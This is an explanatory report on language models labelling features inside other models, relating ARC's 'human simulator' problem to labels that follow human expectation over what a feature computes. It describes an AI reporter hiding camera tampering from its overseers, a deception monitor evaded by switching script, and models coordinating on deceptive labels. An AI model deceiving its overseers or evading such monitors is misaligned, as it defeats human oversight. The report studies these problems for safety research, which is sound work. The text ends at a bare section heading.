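# The human simulator problem in language-model explanations of neural-network features

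## How language models label features inside other models

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts inside another do. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the predictions are good, and nobody decides what any given number is for. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out, researchers know the arithmetic of the finished network exactly but still cannot explain why it produces the behavior they see.

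The model under study is the *target model*. A second model, the *explainer*, describes the target model's features. Each description, usually a phrase of a few words, is a *label*.

### Activations, neurons and features

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from many other units and outputs one number. The neurons that researchers usually study in language models are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers. Researchers say a neuron fires at a token when its activation there is high. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running internal state that later layers use. A neuron therefore has an input side (what makes it fire) and an output side (what it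 adds), and the two need not match.

Many neurons appear to fire for more than one kind of thing, which makes them harder to label. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This can work because most things are rare, so few are present at any one token and their combinations seldom interfere with each other.

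Superposition is one explanation for why a neuron responds to several patterns, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cautions against confusing the two. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of this mixing without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally common patterns, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that fires for two patterns.

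A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the target model's activations in order to pull such mixtures apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature activations *f*ᵢ(*x*), typically much longer than *x* and nearly all zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is feature *i*'s direction, and *b* is a constant offset. In Bricken and colleagues' version, training penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the feature activations, the second of which pushes most activations to zero. They trained on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

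One of the 4,096 features fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. The neuron most correlated with this feature responds to a mix of non-English languages, so someone who inspected only neurons would have been unlikely to notice that the model represents Arabic script separately.

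Researchers again disagree about whether they need this detour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a recent Qwen model have a single role or one dominant role, though some are mixed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis from the start. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. These studies measure different things, and Cammarata concedes that the numbers change with the threshold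 for weak activations.

Who is right makes little difference to labelling, because a neuron and an autoencoder's feature each give one number per token, and the same procedure produces a label for either. The word *feature* can refer to both.

### One labelling run

Researchers use language models to label features because there are too many for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards at 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons, and autoencoders for larger models can have millions of features. For *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open pipeline for labelling autoencoder features and estimated that labelling a million of them would cost about $200.

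A run begins with a large body of text. The researchers feed it through the target model and record how strongly the feature fires on each token. OpenAI used 50,000 texts, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, and Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Software then picks out passages on which the feature was most active. For an invented feature, the record might look like this:

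| Text | Tokens on which the feature fires |
|---|---|
| Send the form by Friday or lose your place. | by (3.1), Friday (8.4) |
| The rent was due at noon. | due (6.0), noon (7.2) |
| Applications close at midnight. | close (4.5), midnight (7.9) |
| We had lunch together on Friday. | none |

Next, the software marks the active tokens for the explainer. OpenAI listed every token with its activation beside it. EleutherAI, a research group that published its own pipeline in 2024, instead put double angle brackets around the active stretch, which would turn the first text into "Send the form <<by Friday>> or lose your place." The explainer receives a batch of these passages and is instructed to describe what the marked tokens have in common. It might return "deadlines and due times", which becomes the feature's label.

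A label depends partly on the feature and partly on which passages the explainer is given. A run that uses only the strongest examples would leave out the fourth row of the table, and "days and times of day" fits the other three rows about as well as "deadlines" does. OpenAI gave its explainer the top 20 passages. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40 passages of 32 tokens each and compared ways of choosing them. When the explainer was given only the strongest passages, its labels were often concise and accurate about those passages but failed to cover the feature's weaker activity. Sampling evenly across all levels of activity could instead produce labels too broad to be useful.

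In this kind of run, the explainer receives only marked text, not the target model's weights or the direction *d*ᵢ. Some newer explainers do take a vector as input.

### What a label can claim

Suppose the invented feature is labeled "deadlines". A reader might take this as a claim about *inputs*, that the feature activates on text that mentions a deadline and not on other text. The reader might also take it as a claim about *information*, that the activation signals to the rest of the model that a time limit applies, whatever the wording or language. Or the reader might take it as a claim about *effects*, that the feature makes the model write more urgently when active, and that switching it off would stop this.

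A label can be slightly wrong even about which inputs activate a feature. On Neuronpedia, a public directory of features and their labels, one feature is labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token on which it fires most strongly is always "forever". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports this case and introduces an explainer that works from the feature's direction, which labelled the feature "forever". Both labels fit the strongest examples, but they differ on whether the feature responds to a meaning or a word, which matters to a reader who wants to know how the model represents permanence.

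If a feature represents the concept named in its label, it should fire on that concept in any form the model can understand. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne took features that had fired on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described content, and checked whether they also fired on the same sentence in Serbian. These features missed the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording.

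The exact multiple deserves little weight, since the test measures the features only at each sentence's last token, and Karne treats the size of the cross-language gaps as an upper bound because of how the features were chosen. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is harder to dismiss. The features missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were identical apart from the letters. The labels gave no indication of where the features would fail. Karne illustrates the danger with a feature labelled "deception" that works well in English but weakens in Serbian Cyrillic, so a monitor relying on it would miss the same deceptive content in that script.

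Claims about a feature's effects are even further from what the explainer sees. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that fires on periods could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The texts it fires on would look the same in both cases. EleutherAI found a real example in a small model called Pythia. The feature fired on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, and the explainer couldn't interpret it until the researchers added a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. The feature promoted gendered pronouns, but nothing in the passages it fired on had indicated this.

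Sometimes a feature's inputs have an obvious pattern, but its effect on the model's output is different. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model's output turned toward war. Together, the inputs and the output suggest something like "war" as in a trade war or bidding war, which neither would have suggested alone. The same researchers compared labels drawn from activating texts with labels drawn from the tokens a feature promotes. The text-based labels were usually better for identifying what triggers a feature, but generally worse for identifying which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying it. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

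*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons both as claims about which inputs activate a neuron and as claims about its causal role. Even the labels in which the explainer was most confident had high error rates as descriptions of inputs, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts named. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, attribute the problem to the kind of evidence used. The text on which a feature fires is correlational evidence, so even a label that summarizes it well cannot specify what would change in the model's computation if the feature stopped firing.

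A feature also may not have the expected effect, or any effect. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, so it could in principle pick up regularities in the text that the target model never uses. Bricken and colleagues recognized this possibility and tested the effect of the Arabic-script feature separately. They set the feature to zero, ran the rest of the model, and found that the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. This gave them evidence about the feature's effects as well as its inputs.

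Most labels are based only on evidence about a feature's inputs, so they can support only claims about inputs. Readers tend to use them for more. Someone who picks a feature by its label in order to steer a model, which means turning the feature up to change the output, is assuming that the label describes the feature's effects, and someone who picks one to monitor for deception is assuming that it describes the information the feature carries. Some researchers are more careful. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents' use of tools, treats its machine-written labels as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names.

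### Uses and checks

Labels serve first as an index. A researcher with hundreds of thousands of features to look through searches the labels for a topic and examines the matches. The same search is useful in a safety audit, where investigators look for traits that a model's developers did not intend or do not know about. Anthropic reports that its staff tried autoencoder features, among other tools, in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions, and these neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

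Interest in such tools is growing because auditors have more reason to look at activations directly. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to what they are doing.

An auditor who relies on a label needs a way to check its quality. People can read it beside the activating texts and judge whether it fits. Another language model, the *simulator model*, can use the label to predict the feature's activations on a set of texts, and the label scores well if the predictions track the real activations. Researchers can also switch the feature off or turn it up and check whether the target model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

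## The human simulator problem and how it carries over to feature labels

Reading a label beside the activating texts is the simplest of these checks. Its main weakness resembles one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organization, described in another setting in December 2021. ARC was studying *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a model to report what it represents about the world when its trainers cannot always tell whether its reports are true. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

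### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system uses a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

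This works until the plans become too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan may keep the diamond safe while another lets a robber swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and produces the same video. People watching the two videos have no reason to prefer the first plan. Yet the predictor got the second video right, which it could hardly have done without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would still work if the system could find plans to fool those too.

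They first propose adding a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't supply correct answers when tampering is invisible, so the reporter learns from the answers they give in easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

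### Two reporters with the same score

To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two nets may represent the world with different variables. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

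One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the values the predictor has already inferred into the person's variables. For the diamond, it would search the points in space for the one where the diamond is and give the matching answer. Another possible reporter, the *human simulator*, takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

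In the easy cases, people reach the correct conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores in training. But if someone tampers with the camera and leaves no visible sign, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. As the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out, a human simulator must give the same answers about any two worlds that look the same on camera.

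If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the direct translator, which is penalized for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they see several ways to make them rare and because they find the problem worrying enough without them. Even with perfect answers, both reporters score equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case where it fails, so they don't argue that training would probably find the human simulator. They describe such failures for a series of proposed remedies.

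### From the vault to the feature

Christiano and colleagues extend the worry to interpretability. If one neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, a researcher could read it directly, but even then the researcher might have found a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond". The problem is harder when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. In those cases, they warn, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that interpretability researchers are looking for. They add that a full set of checks for telling real structure from invented structure could serve as a recipe for automated interpretability.

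*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study by OpenAI researchers, also names the human simulator as a possible failure of models that learn from human supervision. Neither work applies the argument to short labels for single features. This report does so in the numbered argument below, the hospital example and the table of correspondences, with support from studies that mostly had other aims.

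Suppose a feature fires on the colon after a field name when the field has a line to itself, as on a printed form. The topic of the form makes no difference. But the text collection contains thousands of hospital admission forms and almost no others, so every one of the feature's top passages concerns a hospital. In this table a slash stands for a line break:

| Text | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|
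| Patient name: / Ward: / Date admitted: | every colon |
| Consultant: / Blood type: / Next of kin: | every colon |
| The nurse wheeled the patient back to the ward. | nowhere |
| Boat name: / Mooring: / Date paid: | every colon |

The first two rows are typical top passages. Sentences like the third are common in the collection, but a run that uses only active passages leaves them out. The boat form isn't in the collection, so someone would have to write it to find out that the feature fires on it.

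A correct label for this feature would be "field names on a form". The explainer has enough evidence to write it, because the marks always fall on colons and never on "ward" or "patient". Most people who skimmed the top passages would instead call the feature "hospital admissions and patient records". A *faithful explainer*, whose labels track what the feature computes, writes the correct label, while an *expectation-following explainer* writes the hospital one because its labels track what people would expect the feature to mean.

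| In the vault | In feature labelling | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Target model | The model that contains the feature |
| What happens to the diamond | What the feature computes | Firing on the layout of a form |
| Camera footage | Top activating passages | Hospital admission forms |
| Reporter | Explainer | The model that writes the label |
| Direct translator | Faithful explainer | "Field names on a form" |
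| Human simulator | Expectation-following explainer | "Hospital admissions and patient records" |
| Invisible tampering | Counterintuitive feature | A layout feature that looks like a topic feature |

### The argument for explainers

The argument runs as follows:

1. The signal that trains or scores the explainer is human judgment of its labels.
2. Wherever people judge correctly, a faithful explainer and an expectation-following explainer both satisfy that signal.
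3. Where people judge wrongly, their errors are systematic, so a model can learn to predict them.
4. The expectation-following policy is at least as easy to learn as the faithful one, because language models learn from human text.
5. Therefore the signal does not select the faithful explainer.

Taken literally, the conclusion needs only the first two premises, since a signal that two policies satisfy equally well cannot favor either one. The other two premises address the hope that training will produce a faithful explainer anyway. That hope would be reasonable if human mistakes were rare and random and faithful labelling were the easier policy to learn.

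### How much of the signal is human judgment

Many labelling pipelines use no human judgments, which is a serious problem for the argument's first premise. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers on labels found by search. For each feature, it searches for the label that gives the highest correlation between the real activations and those a simulator model predicts from the label. The training signal therefore depends on the feature's actual behavior. This would help in the hospital case if the test passages included ordinary hospital prose. Given the label "hospital admissions and patient records", a simulator model might well predict activity on the sentence about the nurse, where there is none, and this error would lower the label's score.

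Human expectations can still enter through the simulator model. The same study trained its simulator model on existing labels from Neuronpedia, so how it connects a label with activations depends partly on how earlier labels used words. In some projects, people also judge labels directly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's full paper on the GPT-2 XL neurons, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) thank contractors who wrote and evaluated explanations.

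A few human judgments can also influence the assessment of many features. *DECODE* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing failures in automated labelling. Experts assess a small seed set of features, and software helps extend their assessments to the rest. The case study covered 16,384 features. If the experts misjudged the hospital feature in the seed set, the error could spread to similar features.

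So the premise holds fully for an explainer that learns from people's ratings, and only partly for one that learns from activation scores.

### What agreement on easy features leaves open

Suppose a feature fires on "nurse", "surgeon" and "ward" wherever they appear. Both explainers label it "hospital words", and any sensible rater would approve. Testing more features like this would not help anyone tell which explainer wrote the labels.

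Labels are free text, so the two explainers would probably rarely produce the same one even here, but this doesn't help the faithful explainer. The discussion of *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a forum post on the same problem, notes that many different strings of text can be a correct answer. A model that learns by imitation has to pick the one a person would have used, which takes a fairly good understanding of how people think. If training rewards matching an annotator's exact words and the annotator wrote "hospital words", then "clinical vocabulary" scores lower, although both are right. The explainer then practices predicting annotators even on features where nobody is mistaken. Using raters who reject only clearly wrong labels would remove most of this pressure, but the two explainers would then tie again.

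Changing what the raters know is a better way to challenge the premise. Researchers could include features whose function they have already established by experiment and whose top passages would mislead an ordinary reader. The two explainers would give different answers on those features, and only one would score well. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar approach for the vault, in which the person who plans the tampering also writes the answers. They object that a reporter could then simulate a better-informed person and still miss tampering that no person understands. This objection is weaker for the hospital feature, which anyone can understand after testing it on a boat form.

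### Whether people's mistakes are predictable

If each annotator misread features in their own way, the errors would look like noise, so a model could not learn to reproduce them, and averaging over several annotators would remove many of them. There is some evidence that annotators differ in this way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. In some sets, the sentences strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT, a language model from Google, and in others they were chosen at random. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. When the sentences were random, the two annotators assigned to a set disagreed 38% of the time about whether it contained any pattern.

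With sentences that strongly activated a neuron, however, they disagreed only 8% of the time, and both found a pattern in 80% of these sets. The patterns were real features of the sentences but poor guides to the neuron. For example, one neuron's top sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia gave dates for historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

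This is the closest published counterpart to the hospital form. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two causes. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a topic. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%. A model can predict an error with these causes, because it can read the Quora sentences and work out that anyone else who reads them will think of songs.

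The study annotated only 25 neurons, all in the final layer of an old model, and it used whole-sentence activations, whereas labelling runs now use token-level activations. Its percentages may not apply to current features, but the mechanism is not specific to BERT.

Newer evidence comes from machine-written labels. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels that EleutherAI's pipeline produced for 50 autoencoder features and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of features that mainly affect the output, three were hard to read, and two were false. One inadequate label was only a list of tokens, though the feature responded partly to paragraph breaks.

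Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that top activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. This too biases errors toward a single tidy theme.

But a model made these mistakes, and people caught them after looking more closely than a rater normally would. So the premise is well supported for people who judge a label by a quick look at the top passages, but much less so for people who investigate the feature.

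Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, a rate of predictable mistakes well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They can hope for such a low rate because they train only on questions that people answer confidently, and in the vault's easy cases confident people are right. Confidence is a weaker guide for features. The hospital passages, for example, look so consistent that a rater would probably be more confident about this feature than about most others.

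### Whether expectations are easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator may not be simpler than the human simulator, even though it only has to look up each human concept in the predictor's variables. That lookup can grow with the predictor, while the human simulator's model of how people reason has a fixed size.

They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. They imagine people in this world who see only how many cells are alive in each large region and who think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so it grows in proportion to the size of those patterns. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so it grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

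Another reason an explainer can easily simulate people is that it is a language model and has already learned to predict human writing. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that human writing contains many falsehoods, so a model that predicts the likeliest next words will sometimes produce an untrue statement. According to a summary posted under another forum post, *a problem and three ideas*, "say what humans would say" may be a simpler policy for a system that already predicts people than translating its own knowledge into human language.

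The best evidence against this comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which fine-tuned strong models on labels written by weaker ones and measured how far the strong models copied their supervisors' errors. The strong models' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy, so they were copying some mistakes. Where the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels.

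But larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. If the same held for explainers, better models would copy fewer human mistakes without any special effort.

One reason for caution is that the study's supervisors were small models, which the students had not been trained to imitate beforehand. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy. The study's initial experiments also suggested that students generalize better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, but it is easy to imitate the error of calling something a hospital feature because its top passages are all about hospitals.

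Nobody has yet shown in general which policy is easier for an explainer, and the answer probably depends on the feature. To label the hospital feature correctly, the explainer only has to detect that the marks fall on colons that follow field names, which may be no harder than predicting what an annotator would say. Predicting the annotator is more plausibly the easier policy when the feature has a complicated trigger that is hard to describe faithfully and the examples share a familiar topic that could serve as the label instead.

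### Where the two problems differ

The largest difference is that researchers can test a feature. The hard cases in the thought experiment are designed so that people can learn what happened to the diamond only from the reporter. With the hospital feature, a researcher can write a boat form, run it through the target model and record the activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sets a strict standard for such tests, which is that a neuron should activate on all inputs that refer to the concept in its label and on no others. The label "patient records" fails this standard because the feature activates on the boat form and does not activate on a prose sentence about a patient's records.

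The researcher can also switch the feature off. If the model then gets worse at filling in forms of every kind but no worse at hospital stories, that result supports the layout label. Paulo and colleagues developed a score based on the effects of such interventions and found that it could account for features that other scores missed.

Such tests provide facts about the feature, but someone still has to turn them into a description. *DECODE* makes this point when it notes that learned features come with no correct explanation to compare a label against. Someone also has to think of trying a boat form. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them.

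Testing is expensive too. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that writes its own test sentences and intervenes on features, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. For a million features, that would be $390,000 to $1.7 million, compared with the roughly $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for plain labels. Most labels will therefore go without this kind of test.

Who the "human" is also varies. In the vault, it is a person who watches a video. In labelling, it may be an annotator, or a language model that rates labels in an annotator's place and may share the explainer's biases. There may also be no rater. An explainer that works from a prompt, with no training on labels, can still give the hospital feature the equally wrong label "patient records", because people usually describe such passages that way. The argument about training signals doesn't apply in that case, because the expectation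 comes from the explainer's own prior.

An ordinary explainer also has less information than ARC's reporter, because it works only from marked passages. The reporter shares the predictor's computation, so the truth is available to it even when it gives a false answer. If the software had marked whole passages instead of single tokens, no explainer could have told from the top passages whether the hospital feature responded to layout or topic. A wrong label would then have shown only that the explainer had too little evidence. Explainers that take activations as input are closer to the original problem.

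Another difference is that Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with plain answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, while the question of what a feature represents may have no plain answer. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for, and even a faithful explainer could describe those only roughly.

The vault scenario also includes a pressure toward deception that labelling normally lacks. Its AI system searches for plans that look good to people, so a reporter that shares people's blind spots rewards tampering. The hospital feature misleads because of the forms that happened to be in the collection, not because anyone selected it to mislead. Labelling could come under a similar pressure if developers trained target models so that their features received reassuring labels.

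An explainer can mislabel a feature without intending to. To mislabel the hospital feature, it only needs to have learned what people tend to say about a page of admission forms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that natural-language explanations are especially prone to confabulation, because many plausible stories can be fitted to any behavior after the fact. *DECODE* cites findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, but that is a separate danger.

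## Incomplete but faithful labels, and labels that follow human expectation

A wrong label does not by itself show that an explainer follows expectation, because every short label leaves something out. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyzes labels that researchers wrote by hand for 722 autoencoder features in two small language models. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 were distinct. One label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Notes beside it show that some of these features fire in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Across the collection, 70 features have such notes, and the notes for 39 of them contain hedges like "mostly" or "except". The researchers evidently knew that their labels were incomplete, but "plural nouns" may still be true of all 101 features.

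### Two ways to be wrong

An *incomplete but faithful* label describes the feature's actual rule, but too coarsely. It may leave out a condition, which makes it too broad, or leave out some cases, which makes it too narrow. The hospital feature fires on the colon after a field name on a form, so "colons" would be such a label. An *expectation-following* label replaces the feature's rule with the one people would guess from the usual evidence. It is wrong wherever the feature behaves differently from that guess. For example, "hospital admissions and patient records" is wrong for a boat form, where the feature also fires on the colon after a field name.

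The label "colons" might well be wrong more often, since most colons in a large text collection have nothing to do with forms. But anyone who tried it on a few ordinary sentences would soon notice. The hospital label's mistakes are harder to find because they occur on inputs few people would think to check.

### Precision, recall and the "don't stop" feature

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, which sorts text into cases where the feature should fire and cases where it should not. Two numbers then describe how well it sorts. *Recall* is the share of the inputs activating the feature that fit the label. *Precision* is the share of the inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

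$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why a label should be scored on both precision and recall. They imagine a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall but 50% precision, "dog" has perfect precision but 67% recall, and only "pet" is perfect on both. They also show that a common check, in which people judge whether a label fits a neuron's top inputs, measures only recall, so "animal" would pass it.

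The best-known example in a language model is a feature that fires on "stop" only after certain words. OpenAI credits its discovery to Leo Gao, who was also the first on the project to notice that labels were too broad. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues say the feature fires on "don't stop" or "can't stop", while EleutherAI says it fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". By either description, a label that covers every "stop" has high recall and low precision. Gao and colleagues warn that such errors get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

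Labels of this kind are common. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), reports that machine-written labels tend to be too broad, and tests them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn some of its labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of these labels were nearly perfect (F1 of at least 0.995), and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and a search pattern suits a label about particular words better than one about meaning.

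Sometimes the explainer could not have avoided the error. The same study describes a hypothetical feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a collection of text where "Tom" always follows "Hello". The label "Tom" leaves out this condition but would still get a perfect score on that collection.

### Why the better score can go to the worse description

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 uses of "stop", of which 100 follow "don't" or "won't", and the feature fires on exactly those 100. Suppose also that it fires most strongly on passages from motivational writing, such as "Don't stop now, you're nearly there." Someone who read those passages might label the feature "encouragement to persevere".

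That label fits 40 of the 100 uses. It misses the other 60, which include "the bleeding won't stop" and "don't stop on the bridge". It also fits 10 uses on which the feature stays silent, such as "never stop trying". The scores, from these invented counts, are:

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| "encouragement to persevere" | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |

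The label "encouragement to persevere" scores almost three times as high as "the word stop", even though it misstates the rule. The feature depends on which word comes before "stop", not on encouragement. "The word stop" is far too broad, but it correctly states part of the rule.

F1 is a reasonable choice of score. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, it was one of only five that passed both of their sanity checks. Starting from a correct label, one check randomly removes half of the inputs that fit it, and the other randomly adds an equal number of wrong ones. A measure passes if its score drops. These changes imitate labels that are too narrow or too broad, and Oikarinen and colleagues think most real failures are close to one of these. The label "encouragement to persevere" is both too narrow and too broad, and F1 reflects the number of its errors but doesn't show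 that they share a theme.

### Comparing two error rates

A better clue comes from comparing the label's error rate on inputs where people's expectation matches the feature's behavior with its error rate on inputs where it does not. Roughly equal rates suggest that the label is merely incomplete. If nearly all the errors occur where expectation is wrong, the label probably follows expectation.

The comparison needs a separate measurement of what people expect. For example, researchers could show people the passages that activate the feature most strongly, without the label, and ask them to predict whether the feature fires on new inputs. If researchers inferred people's expectations from the label, the label would appear to follow those expectations by construction.

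In the invented case, suppose people predict that the feature fires on exactly the 50 uses of "stop" that sound like encouragement. They are right about 930 uses (40 where the feature fires and 890 where it is silent) and wrong about 70. A simple error rate would be misleading here, because the feature is silent on almost all of the uses people get right. The label "the word stop" is therefore wrong on 96% of those uses, but on only 14% of the uses people get wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of imbalance explains most of the failures in their sanity checks, and many autoencoder features fire very rarely. Counting misses (the feature fires on an input that does not fit the label) separately from false alarms (the input fits but the feature is silent) avoids the problem.

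| Label | Misses where people are right | Misses where people are wrong | False alarms where people are right | False alarms where people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 890 of 890 | 10 of 10 |
| "encouragement to persevere" | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 890 | 10 of 10 |

The rates for "the word stop" are the same whether people are right or wrong, but all the errors of "encouragement to persevere" occur where people are wrong. Real labels would give less clear-cut results.

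Narrow labels show why both misses and false alarms matter. EleutherAI gives "stop" after "don't" as an example of a label that is too narrow for this feature, because it omits "won't". Suppose 60 of the 100 uses follow "don't", including 35 of the 40 that sound like encouragement. The label then misses 5 of those 40 uses (13%) but 35 of the other 60 (58%), because "won't stop" is more often about rain or bleeding than about perseverance. Counting only misses would make this faithful label appear to follow human expectation. However, it gives no false alarms on lines like "never stop trying", which a label that follows expectation would wrongly include.

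Ten such lines are not much evidence, and a single label's errors can be lopsided by chance, so the comparison is more useful for judging an explainer than for judging a label. Over hundreds of features, omissions from faithful labels should fall on both sides, whereas an explainer that follows human expectation would keep making errors where people do.

### When "reasoning" is the expected label

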